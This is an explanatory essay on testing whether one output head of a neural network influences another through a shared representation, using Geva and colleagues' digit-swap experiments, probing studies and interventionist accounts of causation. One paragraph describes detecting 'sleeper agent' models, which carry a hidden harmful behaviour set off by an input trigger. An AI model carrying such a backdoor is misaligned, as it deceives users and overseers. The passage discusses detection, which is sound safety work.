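# Testing whether one output head influences another in a shared neural representation

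## What are output heads, and why ask whether one influences another?

An output head is a small network that turns the internal representation of a larger neural network into one kind of prediction. The larger network, called the encoder or trunk, computes this representation, a long list of numbers, from a text or an image. Several heads can use the same representation. For example, one might sort the input into categories while another picks out a part of it. Sharing the representation saves computation because most of the work happens once and each extra head adds little. For years this was the usual way to adapt one pre-trained language model to several tasks, and many of the newest language models have extra heads that predict several words ahead.

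Heads that share a representation often produce outputs that are consistent with each other. This may be because both heads rely on the same internal information, or only because both outputs derive from the same input. The outputs alone don't show which is true. An experiment can help distinguish the two explanations by changing the shared representation in a way that one head's output suggests and checking whether the other head's prediction changes as expected.

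### A model with two ways to answer

In *What's in Your Head?*, Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021) studied a model that answers questions about short passages. One passage gives the populations of several Moldovan towns, including Cahul (28,763), Soroca (22,196) and Orhei (21,065). A question asks for the combined population of these three towns. The answer, 72,024, does not appear in the passage, so the model has to generate it. Other questions have answers that appear word for word in the passage, so the model only has to mark the right stretch of text.

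The model has a head for each case. Its span head labels each token of the text (a word, a piece of a word, or a single digit) as the beginning of an answer, the inside of an answer, or neither. Its number head writes a number digit by digit. A small classifier then picks one of the two outputs as the model's answer, and the model discards the other.

The encoder E turns the passage and question x into H = E(x), a list with one vector per token. The span head computes S(H), three scores per token. The number head computes N(H), using the vectors in H each time it outputs a digit. Neither head's formula includes the other head's output.

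The span head was trained only on questions whose answer was a stretch of the passage, not to mark the numbers that go into a sum. Yet on questions like the one about Cahul, it often marked exactly the numbers the sum needs. A reader could easily take these for the steps behind the number head's answer, which is a good reason to test whether they are.

### Attention heads and probes

In this field, "head" also commonly refers to an attention head, a component inside a layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. An attention head computes how relevant each position in the text is to each other position, moves information between positions accordingly, and adds the result to the running representation that later layers read (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each layer sums the contributions of many attention heads. Attention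 heads help compute H, which an output head then turns into a prediction.

Probes are more similar to output heads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier that maps a model's intermediate representation to some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher trains the model, freezes it, and then trains the probe on the model's representations. A probe has the same mathematical form as an output head, since both are functions of H.

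Geva and colleagues trained their two heads together with the encoder, so training adjusted the encoder to reduce the errors of both heads, and H came to suit both. Training a probe, by contrast, changes neither the encoder nor H. Joint training gives at least some reason to expect that two heads draw on common information, but nothing in the training pushed the model to use whatever a probe finds.

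Models often don't use the information that a probe can read from their representations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. From the representation that feeds BERT's word-prediction layer, a simple probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then removed from the representation every direction they could find that carried this information. Word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. They point out that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but the final layer didn't need them. When they removed information about parts of speech instead, accuracy fell from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties they tried, how well a probe could read a property had no significant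 correlation with how much removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy.

More recent work shows the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of trials where the model had given a wrong one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "true" or "false". They split the model's representation into thousands of separate features. The features with the most weight in the probe and the features the model's answer was most sensitive to overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%.

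A probe can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the property. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a part-of-speech probe that actually detects word frequency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening in the model. That seems right, and the same caution applies to a trained head, even though knowing how it was trained gives a better starting guess.

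### Parallel and chained heads

The span head and the number head are parallel if each takes the encoder's output, H, as input and neither takes the other's output. If the number head also took the span head's labels as input, the two would be chained, and the formula for the number head would change from N(H) to N(H, S(H)).

Chained heads are easy to test by overwriting the earlier head's output, leaving everything else alone, and seeing what the later head does. The same test is pointless for parallel heads. Replacing every label from the span head with nonsense would not change the number head's output of 72,024, because the labels never reach it. Any connection between parallel heads at the moment of prediction has to lie in H.

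Current language models contain both arrangements, because many of their developers now train them to predict several future tokens at once. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, mostly used parallel heads. Write T for the trunk, A1 and A2 for the first two heads, and U for the last step, common to all heads, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The parallel design then computes the token after next as

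softmax(U(A2(T(x)))),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They also tried a chained design,

softmax(U(A2(A1(T(x))))),

in which the second head works on what the first head produced. It brought no consistent gain on programming tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still chose a chain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes modules that predict the additional tokens one after another. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports that many frontier models have since adopted such modules. Medusa and Hydra, two add-ons for speeding up text generation, have heads that do the same job and use the same kind of hidden state. Medusa's heads are parallel, and each guesses its token independently of the other guesses, according to *EntMTP* (2026). Hydra's heads are chained, so each also receives the tokens that earlier heads have drafted.

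### Why agreement between heads is weak evidence

Suppose the span head marks the three populations, the number head outputs 72,024, and both are correct. Their agreement doesn't show that one influenced the other, because two heads that both handle a passage well will agree about it whether or not they have anything in common internally.

H contains many numbers, and the encoder could easily store the population of Cahul in two separate places, u and v. Suppose the span head depends only on u and the number head only on v. On any ordinary passage, u and v hold the same value because the encoder computed both from the same text, so the two heads will agree. The correlation between their outputs will be high, and a larger sample won't reveal that they depend on different places, because the correlation would be just as high if both heads depended on u.

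The two cases come apart only when u changes and v stays as it was. Ordinary inputs may never bring that about, so somebody has to reach into the network and do it. If the number head's answer follows the change in u, this is shared use: the part of the representation that one head reads also affects the other head's output. If the answer stays put, the agreement came from the common input. (Disagreement proves little either. The number head might use exactly the numbers that the span head marks and then add them up wrongly.)

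Shared use matters most when someone wants to treat one head's output as an explanation of the other's. A user who sees 72,024 next to three highlighted populations can check the sum. If the span head had highlighted Ungheni's 32,828 instead of Cahul's figure, the user might conclude that the model had mixed up two towns, and might know how to correct the answer. All of this assumes that the number head used the highlighted figures. If it didn't, the highlighting is a plausible but false account of how the model computed the answer. Geva and colleagues suggest that developers could routinely train an additional head that extracts information from the input to help with interpretation, but such a head would be useful as an explanation only where shared use holds.

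A detector can give a useful warning without evidence that the model uses the signal it measures. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. The detector scores an input by its position along a single direction in the model's representation. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC of over 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For this, the score only had to rise when the trigger was present.

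Sharkey and colleagues accept merely correlated readouts on the condition that the correlation carries over to the inputs the system will later receive, which is hard to check in advance. Shared use of H would give some reason, though no guarantee, to expect the alarm to keep working on unfamiliar inputs. Shared use also matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour as well as detect it, because changing the part of H behind a warning will change the behaviour only if the behaviour depends on that part too.

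### The test in four steps

In the test, the output of one head, called the guiding head, determines where or how the experimenter changes the representation. The experimenter then compares the prediction of the other head, called the measured head, before and after the change. In the town example, the span head can be the guiding head and the number head the measured head.

1. Read the guiding head. Run the model on the passage and note what the span head marks, say the figure 28,763, along with the number head's normal answer.
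2. Edit H. Change the vectors at the marked position so that they stand for something else, and leave the rest of H alone. If the edit turns the leading 2 into a 3, the figure becomes 38,763.
3. Rerun the measured head. Let the number head compute its answer again from the edited H, and compare it with the answer from step 1.
4. Compare with a control edit. Make a change of the same size somewhere that the guiding head did not point to, and see how much the measured head's answer moves then.

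It is best to predict the new answer beforehand. Here the sum should rise by exactly 10,000, to 82,024. A mere change in the answer is much less informative, since damaging the representation can also change it. Geva and colleagues ran this kind of test on their two heads by swapping digits inside H, and used digits that the span head had ignored as the control. The BERT experiment by Elazar and colleagues follows the same pattern, with a probe as the guiding head and BERT's own word prediction as the measured one.

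The BERT results show that a control edit can completely change the verdict. Removing information about parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the damage came from losing that particular information. Removing information about grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 7%. However, this edit took out 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, and they may well be right, but their evidence is a gap of about five points over the control rather than the full drop of 87.

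## What does "influence" mean when neither head reads the other's output?

The test changes H, but people usually want to draw a conclusion about the two heads. Geva and colleagues, for example, concluded that the spans their span head extracts "affect the output" of the number head, even though nothing passes from one head to the other. Whether that can be right depends on what "affect" means.

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward illustrates this with a barometer in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*. Air pressure determines the barometer's reading and also helps cause storms, so a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm. But turning the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. This is true even if nobody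 turns the needle, because the account depends on what would happen if someone did.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference between seeing a reading and setting one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Write A for the air pressure, B for the reading and S for the storm. Leaving out random factors, the causal model has one equation for each effect:

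B = f(A)
S = g(A)

The operation do(B = low) deletes the first equation, puts B = low in its place, and leaves the second equation alone. The storm still depends on A, which hasn't changed. So

P(S | B = low) ≠ P(S), but P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S).

The first probability is the chance of a storm on days when somebody sees a low reading. The do-term in the last line is the chance of a storm on days when somebody forces the needle down, which is the same as on any other day.

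### What makes an intervention suitable

Some ways of changing a barometer's reading also change the weather, and an experiment that used one of them would wrongly indicate that the reading causes storms. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore set four conditions that an intervention I on X must meet to test whether X (here, the reading) causes Y (the storm).

- M1: I must be the only cause of X. Clamping the needle in place satisfies this, because the needle then stops responding to the air pressure. Hanging a small weight on it doesn't, because the reading still rises and falls with the pressure.
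- M2: I must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Lowering the air pressure over the whole region would lower the reading and might well bring a storm, but the storm wouldn't come about through the reading.
- M3: I must not result from something that itself causes Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose the experimenter checks the air pressure first, and turns the needle down whenever the pressure is low. Storms will tend to follow low settings, though the needle still does nothing.
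- M4: I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. The pressure, the humidity and whatever else brings on storms must stay the same while the needle moves.

The conditions overlap, and lowering the air pressure violates M4 as well as M2. A more familiar violation of M2 is the placebo effect. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because somebody is treating them, in which case giving them the drug affects their recovery even though the drug itself has no effect.

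Experimenters can sometimes do without M1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "soft" interventions, which add a new source of variation to X without cutting X off from its usual causes. For example, giving people random amounts of money on top of their earnings is a soft intervention on income. It can still show the effects of income, provided the added amounts are unrelated to income's usual causes. Adding a vector to H is also soft, because the result still depends on the text. Overwriting part of H is a "hard" intervention, like clamping the needle.

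### Parallel heads and the barometer

Parallel heads have the same causal structure as the barometer and the storm. H takes the place of the air pressure, the span head's output s takes the place of the reading, and the number head's output n takes the place of the storm:

H = E(x)
s = S(H)
n = N(H)

The operation do(s = s′) replaces only the second equation, so n stays the same and one output can't cause the other.

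An experimenter could also change s indirectly, by editing H. This breaks M2, because the edit reaches n directly from H, bypassing s. A change in n, however large or predictable, is therefore no evidence that s causes n. Lowering the air pressure to test whether barometers cause storms would fail for the same reason.

The same edit can be a valid intervention on H. Let X be u, the part of H that the experimenter overwrites, and let Y be n. The edit now fully controls X, and if it leaves the rest of H unchanged, it can affect n only through u. A change in n then shows that u causes n. Read charitably, the conclusion that the extracted spans affect the number head's output means that the representation at the positions the span head marks affects that output.

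M3 needs more care because the guiding head's output decides where the edit goes. That output depends on H, which also affects n in many other ways, so the edit's placement can be correlated with those other effects. This isn't a problem for any single passage, because the experimenter can run it with and without the edit while keeping everything else about H identical.

Comparing marked positions with unmarked ones is less safe. The marked digits may differ from the others in other ways, such as how close they are to words that also appear in the question, and the number head may depend on them for that reason. If edits at marked positions change n more often, the span head's marks predict where the number head is sensitive, but they don't cause that sensitivity.

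### Three claims that "influence" can stand for

Output influence means that one head's output causes a change in the other's. Only chained heads can have it, and you test for it by overwriting s while holding H fixed. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes a similar point about probes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. If the rest of a network took a probe's predictions as input, researchers could change those predictions directly. Real networks don't use the probe's predictions, so researchers have to edit the activations instead.

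Keeping H fixed matters in a chained model because H affects n both directly and through s, and these two effects can cancel out. Woodward discusses the example of birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were equal in size, taking the pills would not change the overall risk, even though they would still be a direct cause of thrombosis. Likewise, an edit to H could leave n unchanged even though s affects n.

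To establish that both heads use u, we must show that changing u changes s and that changing u changes n. The second result alone shows only that the number head uses u.

If the second result is missing, a backup may be the reason. If Cahul's population is in both u and v, and the number head can use either, editing u alone might change nothing. Geneticists have the same problem when one gene takes over for another that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they solve it: they inactivate the backup gene first and then vary the main one. Here, that would mean disabling v and then editing u.

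Influence during training means that one head's errors changed the encoder, which changed H and therefore what the other head produces. This influence acts through the network's weights over many training steps, so it can't be detected by editing a finished model. The obvious test is to retrain the model without one of the heads, as Geva and colleagues did. The span head found on average 56% of the numbers needed for a calculation when trained with the number head, and 20% when trained without it. The two versions did about equally well on questions whose answers appear in the passage, so joint training hadn't simply produced a better span head.

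This is good evidence of influence during training, but it doesn't show exactly what was responsible. Without a number head, the model could not learn from questions with computed answers, so the researchers left those questions out too. Perhaps any other head trained on the same questions would have had the same effect on H.

One head can also influence another during training even if the two don't use the same part of H. Joint training might have led the encoder to store the relevant numbers twice, once for each head. Two heads can also use the same part of H when one of them had no influence during training. A probe, for example, never shaped H, but it may still read a part of H that the network's own output depends on.

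### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once. In *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Romero uses this idea to resolve a puzzle about wholes and their parts. Jamming a gear stops a clock, and stopping the clock stops the gear. Carl Craver proposed that such two-way dependence shows that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon. But combined with Woodward's account of causation, his proposal seems to imply that the clock's running causes its own gears to turn. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the combination either makes being part of a mechanism a form of causation or implies that no part is ever relevant to the whole.

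Romero argues that such experiments are fat-handed. Stopping the clock also stops the gears in the same action, so we need not suppose that a change in the whole caused a change in its parts.

The same reasoning applies to an edit of H that changes both s and n, except that here the fat-handedness comes from editing H and is avoidable. A clock's running consists in the movement of its parts, so nobody could change it without changing at least one part. The outputs s and n are separate, and overwriting s leaves n unchanged.

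A less obvious kind of fat-handedness affects the evidence for shared use. In Geva and colleagues' model, the span head computes its three scores for a token with a single linear layer, so the scores depend on at most three directions in the token's 768-dimensional vector. An edit that replaces the whole vector also changes the other 765, and the number head may respond only to those. This is quite plausible, because the number head needs information about which digit a token is, and that may hardly matter for the span head's task of detecting whether the digit belongs to an answer.

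Replacing whole vectors can thus show that both heads depend on the same position in the text, but not that they depend on the same information there. Testing for shared information would require editing only the directions that the span head reads, so whether the heads appear to share information can depend on which edit the experimenter chooses. Any edit will still be somewhat fat-handed, because changing which digit a vector encodes requires changing several of the numbers in it, but that kind of fat-handedness is harmless.

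### Does the shared part represent anything?

People who say that one head influences another often have a stronger idea in mind: H represents something, such as the population of Cahul, and both heads make use of it. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
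- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Success with a probe supports only the first, according to Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*.

Harding turns each criterion into a test. For information, a probe has to predict the property accurately on inputs it wasn't trained on. For use, the experimenter makes the activations less informative about the property, leaves other information unchanged, and checks whether the network's output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two verbs should end up at about 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has changed the output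 but hasn't shown that the model was using that information.

A test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the model makes. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

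In a two-head test, the guiding head serves as the probe. If the span head marks the right numbers in new passages, the shared representation H carries information about which numbers matter. Editing H and rerunning the number head shows whether that head uses the information. Requiring the new sum to match an exact prediction is a strict version of Harding's requirement that the output change in an expected way.

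The usual two-head test doesn't address misrepresentation, because the experimenter starts with an answer that may well be right and tries to change it. A test of misrepresentation would start with an error. Suppose the model answered 76,089 because it used Ungheni's population of 32,828 instead of Cahul's 28,763. Putting Cahul's figure into the relevant part of H should change the answer to 72,024. If it does, there is good reason to say that H contained the wrong population.

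Harding's standard for use is also higher than most two-head tests can meet. Researchers don't know how the rest of a network decodes a property, so she requires an edit to the representation to reduce the information available to every plausible probe for that property. The predictions of probes for other properties should stay roughly the same. A two-head test that guides the edit with a single head covers only one of the possible decoders.

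Two papers do without a separate criterion for misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for representation, and none of them requires misrepresentation. An internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour.

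Yetman stresses that robust behaviour needn't be successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Similarly, if the number head in a two-head test always subtracted the last population instead of adding it, its answers would be wrong from the start, so removing information about the populations might not make it any less accurate. The answers would still change by a predictable amount whenever a population in H changed. A correctly predicted change is therefore better evidence that the head uses this information than a drop in accuracy.

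### Does the intervention have to be possible?

Under conditions M1 to M4, an intervention is an event with its own causes and effects, which raises the question of whether it could happen. The question doesn't arise for Pearl's do-operator, which sets X to a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of intervention "possibility constrained" and the second a "setting" intervention, and using one or the other can lead to different conclusions about what causes what.

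The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to move the moon that satisfies M2. Bringing in another massive body to pull it away, for example, would probably disturb the tides directly. Woodward accepts the causal claim anyway, because Newton's theory clearly specifies what would happen if only the moon moved.

By contrast, nobody has a clear idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve. One can easily write an equation in which being a kitten rather than a lizard makes an animal warm-blooded, and on the setting view that may be enough for causation. Those who require a possible intervention can object that the equation doesn't describe any change an animal could undergo.

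A neural network doesn't have this physical problem, because an experimenter can write any numbers into H and the number head will compute an answer from them. Both views allow the claim that these numbers affect the answer. But to test whether the population of Cahul, as encoded in H, affects the answer, the edited H has to encode a different figure for Cahul and be otherwise unchanged. If the edit produces a vector unlike any that the encoder computes from real text, it may be unclear whether the vector encodes a population at all.

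*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an extreme case in which some part of a network's activations has the same value for every input. Researchers could still change the network's behaviour by steering this part, which usually means adding a chosen vector to it. Copying in its value from another input would never have any effect, because the two values would be the same. The setting view correctly counts this part as a cause of the output, but because the part never varies, it can't explain why the network answers one question differently from another. *Causal Abstraction* concludes that steering may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons.

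The same distinction applies to two heads. Any edit that works is enough to control the number head, but explaining its ordinary answers requires edits that stay close to what real inputs produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks one part of this requirement, the size of the edit, by rescaling a steering vector to the size of a naturally occurring difference between two prompts and testing whether it still works.

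## What did the first test between two trained heads find?

Geva and colleagues swapped vectors that the encoder had computed from the passage. The edited representation therefore stayed fairly close to what real inputs produce, although each swapped vector was in a position where the encoder would not have put it. On 6,051 questions, swapping a digit that the span head had singled out changed the number head's answer 40.65% of the time, compared with 0.03% for swapping two digits that the span head rated as irrelevant.

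A gap that large can't be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the number head takes digits from the places the span head marks. Whether it is evidence for anything more depends on the details of the edit and the control.

### Was it really the first?

Other researchers had already used one trained head to guide changes to a shared representation. In *Sequence to Better Sequence*, Mueller, Gifford and Jaakkola (2017) trained an encoder together with a decoder and a predictor. The decoder turns the encoder's vector z back into a sentence, and the predictor estimates some outcome for the sentence, such as how often people will share a headline. To improve a sentence, they moved z in the direction that raised the predicted outcome and then decoded the result. The predictor was the guiding head, and the decoder was the measured head.

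Mueller and colleagues also recognized that some dimensions of z might matter only to the predictor, so that changing them would raise the predicted outcome without improving the sentence. They added a training penalty on the difference between F(z) and F(E(D(z))), where F is the predictor, D the decoder and E the encoder. The penalty is small if the predicted outcome stays the same after z is decoded into a sentence and encoded again. Their decoder's sentences may improve with the predicted outcome partly because of this penalty, so their results are weak evidence about heads trained without one.

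Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came closer to a test. Their network plays a video game, and has one output that estimates the chance of finishing the level and nine that determine the next move. They looked for features in a hidden layer that affected the estimate, found one that responded to buzzsaws, and removed it from the input to the next layer. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. So a feature they had found through the estimate also affected the agent's moves.

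Other early work lacks some part of the test. In *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) trained a decoder and a property predictor together, but used a separate model to decide how to change the shared vector. In *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, Wang, Hua and Wan (2019) guided their edits with a separately trained classifier, which makes the classifier closer to a probe. In *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017) measured how much each hidden feature of an image network contributed to two trained outputs, but did not use either output to choose what to change.

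Geva and colleagues claim only to be the first to analyse the outputs of heads that the model isn't using for its answer. Their test is the first between two trained heads only in the sense that, among these experiments, it is the earliest to use a trained head's predictions to choose a different edit for each input and to compare that edit with a control chosen from the same predictions.

### The questions and the model

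The questions come from *DROP*, a collection of 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them about sports games or history. The people who wrote the questions could submit only those that an existing question-answering system got wrong (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019). About two thirds of the answers are numbers. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% needed subtraction, 16.5% counting and 11.7% addition.

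The model builds on GenBERT, which Geva, Gupta and Berant made from BERT by adding a decoder that writes numbers (*Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, 2020). The decoder and encoder are "tied", meaning they use the same weights. GenBERT also splits every number into single digits, so 28,763 has a separate vector for each digit and an experimenter can move one digit's vector without moving the others. Before training GenBERT on DROP, its developers trained it on automatically generated arithmetic and word problems. This raised its DROP score from 49.3 to 72.3 F1, a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

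Geva and colleagues kept GenBERT's decoder as the number head and replaced its span head with one that can mark several spans of text. The new head had little practice marking several spans in training, because fewer than 5% of DROP's questions have answers with more than one. To find out what the head marks when the answer must be computed, they had crowdworkers identify the numbers in the passage needed for the calculation in 400 such questions, an average of 1.95 per question. Only one worker labelled each question, though the researchers reviewed the work regularly.

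### What joint training did to the span head

The table compares the original model with a version trained without the number head and with three versions whose heads share less. Recall is the fraction of the needed numbers that the span head marked, and precision is the fraction of its marks that were needed.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Questions with every needed number marked | Spans per question | F1 on DROP |
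|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both heads | 0.56 | 0.60 | 41% | 2.1 | 70.4 |
| No number head | 0.20 | 0.32 | 10% | 1.0 | 35.6 |
| Two-layer span head | 0.48 | 0.72 | 26% | 1.2 | 70.4 |
| Four-layer span head | 0.47 | 0.71 | 24% | 1.2 | 70.6 |
| Decoder not tied to encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 27% | 1.2 | 71.0 |

Besides raising recall, joint training increased the number of spans the span head marked per question from one to about two, close to the number the calculations need. Geva and colleagues found a similar change on a separate set of maths word problems that neither version had seen in training.

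They suspected that the effect depends on the heads sharing most of their parameters. To check, they gave the span head extra layers of its own in one test and untied the decoder from the encoder in another. Recall fell to about 0.48 both times, which they take as a sign that looser sharing weakens the effect.

That may be right, but much of the fall could come from the looser versions marking fewer numbers. A head that marks only one number in a two-number subtraction can't have a recall above 0.5 on that question. The looser versions' marks were more often correct, with a precision of around 0.7. These versions seem to be at least as good at picking out a number that matters, but to mark too few numbers.

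F1 on DROP hardly changed across the versions with both heads, and the version with the untied decoder scored slightly higher than the original. The number head evidently doesn't need a span head that finds all the right numbers.

In the original model, questions on which the span head had higher recall also tended to have better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.35. Like any agreement between heads, this shows little about shared use. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) has a related proof for networks in which random noise affects both the encoder and the heads. It splits the covariance between two heads' uncertainties, a and b, into two terms:

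Cov(a, b) = E[Cov(a, b | H)] + Cov(E[a | H], E[b | H])

Fixing H leaves only each head's own independent noise, so the first term is zero and all the covariance comes from variation in H. That variation need not be in a part of H that both heads use. The same holds for parallel heads without noise, because fixing H fixes both outputs.

### The swap, step by step

To write each digit of an answer, the number head gives every token in the question and passage a weight, and adds up the tokens' vectors in those proportions. This is called cross-attention. It uses each token's vector in two roles: as a key, which helps determine the token's weight, and as a value, which is the content that enters the sum. Normally both come from H. Geva and colleagues left the keys alone and changed the values:

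1. Among all the digits in the input, find the digit i that the span head rates as most likely to begin a span.
2. Pick another digit, j, at random.
3. Swap the value vectors of i and j, so that the number head gets j's content when it attends to i, and the other way round.
4. Run the number head again and compare its answer with the original one.

The control skips the first two steps and swaps the two digits that the span head rates as most likely to lie outside any span.

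A little algebra shows when a swap can matter. Let a_i and a_j be the weights of the two digits and v_i and v_j their values. Before the swap, the two digits contribute a_i v_i + a_j v_j to the sum. Afterwards they contribute a_i v_j + a_j v_i. The difference is

(a_i − a_j)(v_j − v_i).

So the swap has no effect if the number head weights the two digits equally, including when both weights are zero.

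The researchers ran this test on the 6,051 questions in DROP's development set for which the model had produced a number. Swapping the marked digit changed 2,460 answers, while the control changed two.

Several things can explain why nearly 60% of the answers stayed the same. Some questions ask for a count, such as the number of field goals in a game, which doesn't depend on how long the field goals were. Sometimes the random digit will have matched the marked one. The procedure also picks the highest-rated digit even if the span head marks nothing, and about 40% of the spans that head marked on the annotated questions weren't needed. Finally, the encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vectors of neighbouring digits may contain enough for the number head to recover the original number. The 40.65% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the two heads rely on the same digits.

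### One swap by hand

Take the question about the combined population of Cahul, Soroca and Orhei. Suppose the span head's favourite digit is the leading 2 of Cahul's 28,763, and the random digit is the 7 at the end of 102,457, the population of Balti. The number head now gets a 7 where it would have got a 2. If it otherwise does the same calculation, it should arrive at

78,763 + 22,196 + 21,065 = 122,024

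instead of 72,024. The answer rises by 50,000, which is the difference between the two digits, 5, times 10⁴. Balti's last digit has become a 2, but the question doesn't ask about Balti.

Geva and colleagues call a change predictable if it has this form. With d and d′ for the swapped digits and n and n′ for the answers before and after, they check whether

|n − n′| = |d − d′| × 10ᶜ

for some whole number c. This was true of 543 of the 2,460 changed answers, or 22.1%.

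The rule misses some perfect calculations. If the random digit had been the 9 in Soroca's 22,196, both numbers would be part of the sum, and the correct new answer would be 98,763 + 22,126 + 21,065 = 141,954. The change is 69,930, which is 7 × 9,990, so the rule would count it as unpredictable.

It is also too lenient, because it ignores both the direction of the change and the decimal place. In the Balti example, an answer of 72,019 would pass because it differs from the original by 5. For simple sums, you can work out the exact new answer from the digit's position, and checking for that answer would have made the test much harder to pass by luck.

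### Is 22.1% better than chance?

The paper compares 22.1% with a 10% rate for random guessing, but doesn't derive the 10%. The right baseline depends on how the answers would change if the swap merely disturbed the number head.

One possibility is that a disturbance replaces one digit of the answer with another at random. There are 45 pairs of different digits. Nine of them differ by 1, eight by 2, and so on down to a single pair that differs by 9. If the swapped pair and the pair in the answer are independent, the chance that they have the same difference is

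(9² + 8² + … + 1²) / 45² = 285/2025 ≈ 14.1%.

That would produce about 346 matches, still far below the observed 543.

Other assumptions give different results. If disturbed answers are usually off by 1, or by 10 or 100, they will match whenever the swapped digits differ by 1. That is true of 9 of the 45 pairs of digits, or 20%, and would produce 492 matches by chance. The observed number would then be only about 2.6 standard errors above chance. But if a disturbance tends to scramble several digits, matches would be rare and 10% would be too high. The digits in real passages also aren't equally common, which shifts all these figures.

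It would be better to estimate the chance rate from the experiment itself, by keeping the observed changes in the answers, randomly reassigning the swapped pairs to the questions, and counting the matches. I would guess the rate is somewhat above 10% and clearly below 22.1%, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate it.

Geva and colleagues conclude from the predictable changes that the model performs the same computation with a different argument. This is a reasonable explanation for many of the 543 cases, but those cases are only 9% of all the questions. The other 1,917 changed answers may come from calculations that the rule misses, or from damage.

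The model's original answers were correct in 76% of the predictable cases and 69% of the unpredictable ones. If the unpredictable cases are those 1,917, the change was predictable for about 24% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones. This difference is in the expected direction, because a model that has found the right numbers should respond more predictably when one of them changes. But it is small, and easy questions could also produce it if they involve simpler sums.

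### What the control rules out

Swapping vectors does not in itself disrupt the number head, since 6,049 of the 6,051 control swaps had no effect on the answer.

It is much less useful for judging whether the span head is a good guide. The control digits are the ones the span head rates as least relevant. In the Moldovan passage they might come from the census year, which hardly anyone would expect to affect the combined population of three towns. The number head probably gives such digits almost no weight. If so, the algebra above already implies that swapping them will do nothing. A crude rule, such as picking the number closest to a word from the question, might have beaten this control just as easily.

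Harder comparisons were available, such as swapping two digits chosen entirely at random. Another was to swap numbers that the crude rule picks out but the span head doesn't, and see whether the answer changes less often.

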